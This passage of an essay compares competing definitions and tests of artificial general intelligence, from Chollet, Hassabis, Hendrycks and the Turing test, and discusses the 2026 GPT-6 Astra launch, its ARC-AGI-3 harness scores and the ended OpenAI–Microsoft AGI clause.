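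Critics also complain that the test misses whatever makes clever models seem foolish. In one example, a programmer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. The model followed the instructions exactly and made the code much more confusing. When asked afterwards whether the change had been a good idea, it said no. A person who did this would seem to lack judgement, but it isn't obvious which of the ten abilities had failed. It might be planning or common sense, which are both on the list, but a model could answer short questions about either correctly and still behave like this with real code.

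### Learning new skills, and general relativity

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Each puzzle in ARC, a well-known set he created, shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The answer is either right or wrong, so the puzzles do not test whether a system can meet an unspoken standard of quality.

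Of all these definitions, Chollet's depends most on how a system acquired its ability. If two networks play chess equally well but one needed a thousand games to learn and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Models' intuition would therefore rate lower than a person's even where it is equally accurate, because models have seen far more examples. The definition does not depend on what happens inside the network as it plays or whether it feels anything.

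Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, sets a higher bar. According to The Free Press Journal (October 2026), he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The system could not have read the answer, and physicists could compare its equations with Einstein's. The test might also reveal some research taste, since few physicists of the time were looking for a new theory of gravity. But if the researchers told the system to look for one, they would have made that choice for it, much as mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude helped to prove it. Failure would be hard to interpret, because today's models learn from far more text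 than survives from before 1911. Almost no person would pass either, so the test is much stricter than the definition it is meant to check.

### The claim that models already qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who think current models already have general intelligence. They start with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can do, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They then refine this to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", a phrase that the AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) quotes and disputes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth covers mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing these well. They use clear cases, such as people, to show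 what is sufficient. They set no cut-off because "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

Their main argument is that it would be unfair to demand that a machine know everything or do every task, since no individual can. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in one Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, problem solving at PhD level, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The group thinks the best models had reached both tiers. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later the same year is arguably an example.

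The group's definition includes tasks with unspoken standards, but a system can fail many of them and still qualify. The definition does not consider how a system does the tasks, because when we assess other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". Unlike the charter, it does not require autonomy either. The group compares models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only spoke when someone asked it a question.

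They also don't accept that slow learning counts against a system. They write that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as someone who took one year. In a comment on Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi replied that the gap between an infant and a language model is too large for this comparison, and that the simplest explanation is that babies recognise patterns while models rely on quantity. Freschi is right about the size of the gap, but a model that relies on quantity can also recognise patterns. The small network that learned to add on a circle went through its examples thousands of times and still learned a general method.

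| Definition | Tasks with unspoken standards | How the system gets its results | Feeling or consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Count if people pay for them | Irrelevant, but it must work largely unaided | Not required |
| Morris and colleagues | Count, in comparison with people who have the skill | Irrelevant | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A few count, but specialist and physical skills don't | Matters somewhat, since workarounds don't count | Not required |
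| Chollet | Could count, but the puzzles have right answers | Depends on how much knowledge and practice it needed | Not required |
| *Nature* comment | Count, but a system may fail many | Irrelevant | Not required |
| Hassabis | Count, as part of the full human range | Irrelevant, though the 1911 test limits what it may learn from | Not mentioned |

### The objection that behaviour is not enough

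Salvaggio argues that the *Nature* comment assumes functionalism, which Salvaggio takes to mean that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks intelligent, so using that text as evidence of intelligence is circular. Salvaggio would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. Concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference, and models do not, for example, value truth as a lawyer should.

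Strictly speaking, this is closer to behaviourism. For a functionalist, a mental state's role includes its connections to other states inside the system, so two systems with the same behaviour could have different minds. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also in the comments on Daily Nous, objects that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could do any task that someone can set through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviourism implies that the table is intelligent, whereas a functionalist can deny this because nothing inside the table works like a belief or a plan.

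No real system could be such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible messages of 100 words is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has only billions or trillions of weights, so it must use general mechanisms for much of what it does, as Haiku did when it used the same 6 + 9 for sums and for journal dates. Good behaviour across many new tasks is therefore some evidence about what is inside. Maudlin knows that the table is impossibly large and says that the point is conceptual. Maudlin also argues that how a thing came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour. A shopper who knows that people are making convincing fake fruit should look more carefully at the apples. That is a good reason to test models more strictly than people, but it doesn't tell us how they will do.

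The charge of circularity is strongest for conversation, since developers do train models to sound helpful and natural. It is weaker when an answer can be checked by something other than a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. But Salvaggio thinks a machine consoling a lonely person can provide words but not presence. If the person wants to be with someone who cares, only something that cares can do the task. A definition that doesn't mention feelings could still require them if its list of tasks included one like this.

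Quattrociocchi and Capraro, who have studied models' judgements of news sources, also replied to the comment, with the psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They cite an old experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen. The birds presumably did not do this as we would, and few people would credit them with general intelligence. But the definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, also concerns behaviour, since it is about an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Their better argument is that models remain unreliable outside tests, where the wording of a request can change the result, as it did with the car wash. They also say that models' solutions to open mathematical problems mainly recombine existing techniques,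 which is harder to maintain after the results from later in 2026.

### Practical know-how

In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, the philosopher Barry Smith (2024) criticises definitions that require AGI to be able to learn "any intellectual task that a human can". (He is not Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguished reckoning from judgement.) Barry Smith begins with a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2024, after Musk predicted an AI smarter than any person by the following year. Marcus listed things that ordinary people can do but that he thought AI would not manage by the end of 2025, including learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, babysitting in an unfamiliar home and looking after a frail elderly person.

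All of these take practical knowledge, which people show by doing things rather than by stating facts. Speaking takes it too, since English has two "th" sounds, one in "this" and one in "thing", and most speakers use each in the right place without knowing that there are two. Barry Smith thinks theoretical knowledge itself rests on practical knowledge, such as a scientist's sense of whose results to trust. A definition that mentions only intellectual tasks may therefore leave out the practical knowledge that makes those tasks possible.

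Barry Smith also predicts that AI will never succeed at reading medical scans to diagnose and treat patients, managing a company or commanding a special forces squadron. Smith argues that these tasks involve complex systems, such as families and markets, whose past behaviour is not representative of their future behaviour, and counts every conversation as such a system. But chatbots do converse, and the same paper lists producing and interpreting language among AI's successes. Speaking a language is also Smith's own example of practical knowledge, so models can evidently do at least some of what such knowledge lets people do. People also struggle to predict complex systems, as experts' poor record at long-range political forecasting shows.

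The complaint about definitions is stronger than the prediction, though it depends on what "intellectual" covers. Barry Smith counts managing a company as an intellectual task, and if that is right, the definition already includes a great deal of know-how. Whether physical skill is included is less clear. The wording of the OpenAI charter does not exclude physical work, since people pay for plumbing and nursing, though Smith says the charter ignores it. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. If they are right, the charter sets a much lower bar than its wording suggests.

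In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and two co-authors called AGI a vague goal, partly because a system dangerous enough to threaten national security might not qualify if it could not "fold clothes or drive cars". *A Definition of AGI*, published seven months later, avoids this problem by leaving out physical skills. The *Nature* group also leaves them out, and notes that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story argued that the group is inconsistent, because it defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body, but then calls the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias.

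### A system that falls short on twenty tasks

Suppose a system matches experts on 80 of 100 cognitive tasks but does clearly worse than them on the other 20. Those 20 require unspoken judgement, such as deciding which papers to ignore or which safety proposal is more promising.

The system easily meets the *Nature* group's definition, since no human expert matches the experts in 80 fields. It also reaches the level that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines for agents that can operate across most human task domains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The system may reach that level even on some of the 20 tasks, because the median person isn't an expert in them either. It fails Hassabis's definition because the 20 tasks draw on abilities that people have. We can't apply Chollet's definition until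 we know how much practice the system needed for the 80 and how quickly it could learn the other 20.

Whether the system qualifies under Morris and colleagues' scheme is unclear. Eighty tasks are "most" of 100, which would make it at least a Competent AGI. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" and give 90 per cent as an example, which this system would not reach. They leave the exact number as an open research question.

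Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the verdict depends on what kind of judgement the 20 tasks involve. If they all require specialist know-how, which the test leaves out, the system could score 100 per cent and be an AGI. If they include everyday judgements, such as what a friend probably believes, it will score below 100 per cent. Weighting the abilities differently would change the score but not this verdict, because only 100 per cent counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise notes that the definition requires parity across the whole profile. Scores below 100 per cent are less informative. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent for speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it cannot retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about this, accept that other weightings could be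 reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

Under the charter, the verdict depends on what the tasks are worth. Suppose employers pay *w* times as much for each of the 20 judgement tasks as for each of the others. The system's share of the valuable work is then

80 / (80 + 20*w*)

Suppose a system can do 80 per cent of tasks but lacks the judgement needed for the rest. If all the tasks pay the same, its share of the work by value is 80 per cent. If the tasks that need judgement pay four times as much, its share is exactly half, which is no longer "most", and at six times as much it is 40 per cent. The system must also outperform people, so matching them may not be enough unless speed and cost count. And it has to be highly autonomous. If a typical job combines five tasks picked at random, the chance that none of them needs the missing judgement is about 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent,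 so the system could do only about a third of jobs on its own.

Even without wages, the answer for the same system depends on how someone draws up the list of tasks. If they group the 20 tasks it fails under one heading, "professional judgement", it succeeds at 80 out of 81, or 99 per cent. If they split each of the 20 into five, it succeeds at 80 out of 180, or 44 per cent.

Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence avoids choosing a list by including every environment that a computer program can describe, and giving each one the weight

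2^(−*K*)

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. If each judgement task took only ten bits more to describe than the others, it would count about a thousandth as much, and the system's share would be over 99.9 per cent. Tasks whose standards nobody can state briefly would hardly count at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) concludes that general intelligence cannot be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices. Weights can still be sensible for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to predict the effect on employment has good reason to use wages.

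### Where the dispute over intuition matters

None of the six definitions requires a system to feel a hunch. People who think intuition has to be felt, or that a judge has to care about the world, can therefore agree that a system is an AGI and still deny it has intuition. They would disagree about AGI only if the list included tasks like Salvaggio's, where people want someone who cares.

The difference between a model that recognises situations and one that only reproduces wording matters most under Chollet's definition, because a system that has learned only wording will need a lot of new practice when the task changes. It matters somewhat under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and under the other definitions only if it affects results, as when a model fails on an unfamiliar case.

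Hassabis's definition and a strict version of Morris and colleagues' scheme both depend heavily on how well models judge cases that no rule settles. If Harry Collins is right that some expert judgement is available only to members of communities that models cannot join, no language model will meet either. Nor will any meet the charter's definition if most well-paid jobs require such judgement. But even if Collins is right, a model could still score 100 per cent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out specialist know-how, or satisfy the *Nature* group's definition, which allows for such failures.

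## Who decides that a system is AGI, and by what judgement

The system that matched experts on 80 of 100 tasks was easy to classify because the example stated which tasks it could do. In practice, someone has to find out. If one task is settling a dispute, a grader has to read the system's proposal and decide whether a good mediator would have done as well. The grader can use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to know what to look for. But Polanyi's point about manuals applies to rubrics too. The grader still has to see whether an answer meets a criterion, and may not be able to explain how they can tell.

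### The Astra announcements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

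OpenAI's charter has included a definition of AGI since 2018. In the April interview *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman mentioned this definition but added that "everyone has their own intuitions about what AGI is", and put the models of the time about 80 per cent of the way there. He didn't explain what the percentage measured. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before Astra's launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but that this had not happened. He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He did not estimate how much paid work Astra does better than people, which is the measure in the charter's definition.

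*Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer* (PYMNTS) reports that Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips Astra trained on. It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, although R&D World quotes him conceding that the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia were zero. Gary Marcus replied to the September post that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

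TechSpot thought Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. His commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. Brockman has seen more models at close range than almost anyone, so his impression is some evidence. But nobody has had the chance to become good at recognising AGI. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include practice with clear feedback, and no one has found out for certain whether an earlier claim of this kind was right.

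### What the AGI Society found

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a journal and a conference on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It therefore compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

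Astra's score was nearly perfect on the hardest level of FrontierMath, but it got 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 on AutomationBench. The comparison gives no rule for combining these scores, and no such rule is generally accepted. Other tests had no Astra result. The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by producing something its designers cannot explain.

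The society also asks which system the claim was about. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. When the society wrote, the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The society warns against crediting one system with the combined work of several.

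Many of the proposed tests need a human judge. In the Coffee Test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and somebody has to decide what counts as an ordinary kitchen. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. That threshold is exact, but one of the tasks is to write books of Pulitzer Prize standard, which the prize's judges assess without a checklist.

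Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks he and Brundage had listed. Some of those tasks look to Forrester more like superintelligence. His accusation is a little unfair, since Marcus and Brundage published their list well before Astra existed. But even someone who has helped write two precise standards, as Marcus has, must choose which one to apply.

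### One test with two scores

The best evidence about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test series that François Chollet began with his coloured grids. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. The test measures whether the player succeeds and how many actions this takes. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

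Earlier in 2026, leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for Astra, using two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games.

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Changing the harness made more difference than letting the model think for longer. Astra scored from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort in the standard harness, and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting in the other. It also beat the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, using about half as many actions on average.

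OpenAI's announcement gave only the higher figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the software deserved the credit. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. But human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and the standard harness takes that memory away from the model. Both arguments are reasonable, and further testing of Astra would not settle the matter, because someone has to decide whether the candidate for AGI is the network alone or the network with the software around it.

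ARC Prize celebrated the result but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. ARC Prize had given the same warning when it launched the test, before any model came close, so it did not raise its standard after a model had met it.

### Three experts and one model

Two weeks after the launch, Scientific American asked several AI researchers what AGI means. Musser reports three quite different answers in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

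Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. He separates generality from ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people can ask a system that has mastered language to do almost anything.

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's systems do not qualify as AGI. In his view, a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, but stricter, because the system must learn more efficiently than people do.

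Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, has been using Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd complaint, because a system that can do whatever a leading researcher can do would meet most definitions of AGI. He also finds that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is an expert's intuition of the kind this dispute is about. He may well have noticed something real, but nobody else can check it until someone describes what Astra would have to produce to prove him wrong.

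These three would probably agree about most of what Astra can do, but they disagree about what the word requires, so more test results would not lead Agüera y Arcas and Bach to agree.

### People as the measuring instrument

Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so in 1950 he proposed a game in its place. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his well-known figures, five minutes of questions and a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer, were a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the standard for passing.

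Turing's imitation game relies on the interrogator's hunch instead of a definition. William Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes it as a way of judging something to be intelligent more than as a formal test, and argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who chat in a friendly way and notice nothing wrong, from incredulous ones, who know where machines tend to fail and look there. A model that passes with credulous judges can therefore fail with incredulous ones.

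*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports the best-known modern version of the Turing test. An interrogator talks by text with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. In 2025 interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Random guessing would have given about 50 per cent. Interrogators were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 per cent of the time. The main result also held in a further study that gave interrogators 15 minutes.

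Interrogators explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style, the flow of the conversation and the witness's personality more often than by knowledge or reasoning. An instruction to adopt a persona changes much the same things, and without that instruction the models did not reliably pass. People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, as the gambling task showed. But a machine that is judged human more often than real people are has probably matched how interrogators expect people to sound, which is different from having general intelligence.

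*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that when judges in a Turing test are often wrong, that result alone cannot show whether the model was skilful or the judges were weak. In its test, held in Finnish, judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that these judges would be right 60% of the time in a longer test.

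Judges do better when they can hear the speaker. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 73 per cent of recorded dialogues. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent, and several of them classified nearly everything as human speech. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent, but it is well behind the leading models of late 2026.

Interrogators have talked to people all their lives but have had hardly any practice at spotting machines built to resemble them. Outside an experiment, they seldom learn whether the stranger in a chat was a program, and the programs change every few months. Training with feedback might make them better at detecting machines, but a system could be easy to detect and still do most of what people do.

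### A panel written into a contract

For some years, a lot of money depended on who would decide that AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to this arrangement.

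The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can count profits, but the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate them, which someone would have had to judge before the money came in. Profit is also a strange measure of intelligence, since a clever system in a crowded market might earn far less than a fairly dull one elsewhere.

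In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel was an improvement, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so neither was a good judge. But the companies did not explain in their announcement how the panel would reach its verdict. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved remained the same.

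The arrangement seems to have ended two months later. On 27 April a new agreement gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read this as the end of the clause. The text does not mention the panel, but Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing supports their reading. When Brockman, OpenAI's president, said four months later that AGI was here, the claim no longer cost Microsoft anything or needed the panel's verification.

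### Tests, panels or a different word

Anyone can check a written test. ARC Prize published its own figures for Astra on the day of the launch, including one far below the figure OpenAI advertised. Without that test, the public would have had little except Brockman's impression and OpenAI's own scores. People who write a test can also learn from the results that their own intuitions were wrong. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game, and Astra's results contradicted this.

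The main objection to written tests is that they leave out whatever nobody could write down, such as a grader's sense that a piece of work is good. Developers then have a strong incentive to improve their systems on what the tests include. Adding more tests helps, but somebody has to notice what the old ones missed. ARC Prize now wants to evaluate open-ended innovation, which will be much harder to score than a game with fixed rules.

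Expert panels can deal with things a test's designers did not foresee. Rapaport notes that Turing compared his game to the oral examinations that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A panel could change a case halfway through or follow up an odd answer. Its members might even notice, like the fire captain, that something is wrong before any of them can say what.

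But experts disagree. The safety researchers who compared proposals for *TASTE* agreed barely more than half the time before they had talked. A panel can reduce ordinary mistakes by voting, provided its members are all answering the same question. If five members are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. But if members define AGI differently, as Agüera y Arcas and Bach do, a vote would mostly show which definition had more supporters, and whoever appointed the members would in effect have chosen the answer.

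A panel would therefore need a definition of AGI before it started. It could also judge unlabelled work from people, the candidate and a much weaker system, as the Turing test researchers did with ELIZA. If the experts could not tell the weak system from the people, their verdict on the candidate would mean little.

Others would drop the term, or at least stop treating it as a goal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of ability brings sudden effects on the economy. Companies take years to adopt a technology, so governments and businesses would learn little about what to do next from an announcement that a system is AGI. In the same year Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They think this creates an illusion of agreement and draws attention away from more specific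 aims, and that more kinds of people should have a say in choosing those aims.

Some in the industry had reached a similar position. According to *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*, a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before the launch. In January, the novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), reached much the same practical conclusion from nearly the opposite view of the facts. He wrote that AGI is already here, that we will never know exactly when it arrived, and that we can move on to new questions.

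The Astra launch supports the case for more specific terms. Brockman's remarks about AGI made headlines, but OpenAI used a narrower category to decide who could use the model's strongest abilities. Axios reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

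Dropping the term "AGI" in favour of a list of narrow ratings would leave open the general question people were asking, which is whether machines can now do most of what people can do. Someone choosing a career has good reason to want an answer, and would have to combine the ratings somehow. OpenAI has also promised to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would be harder to hold the company to that promise if nobody would say what the word means. Narrower terms need judgement too, since someone at OpenAI had to decide which systems count as well protected in order to rate Astra "critical".
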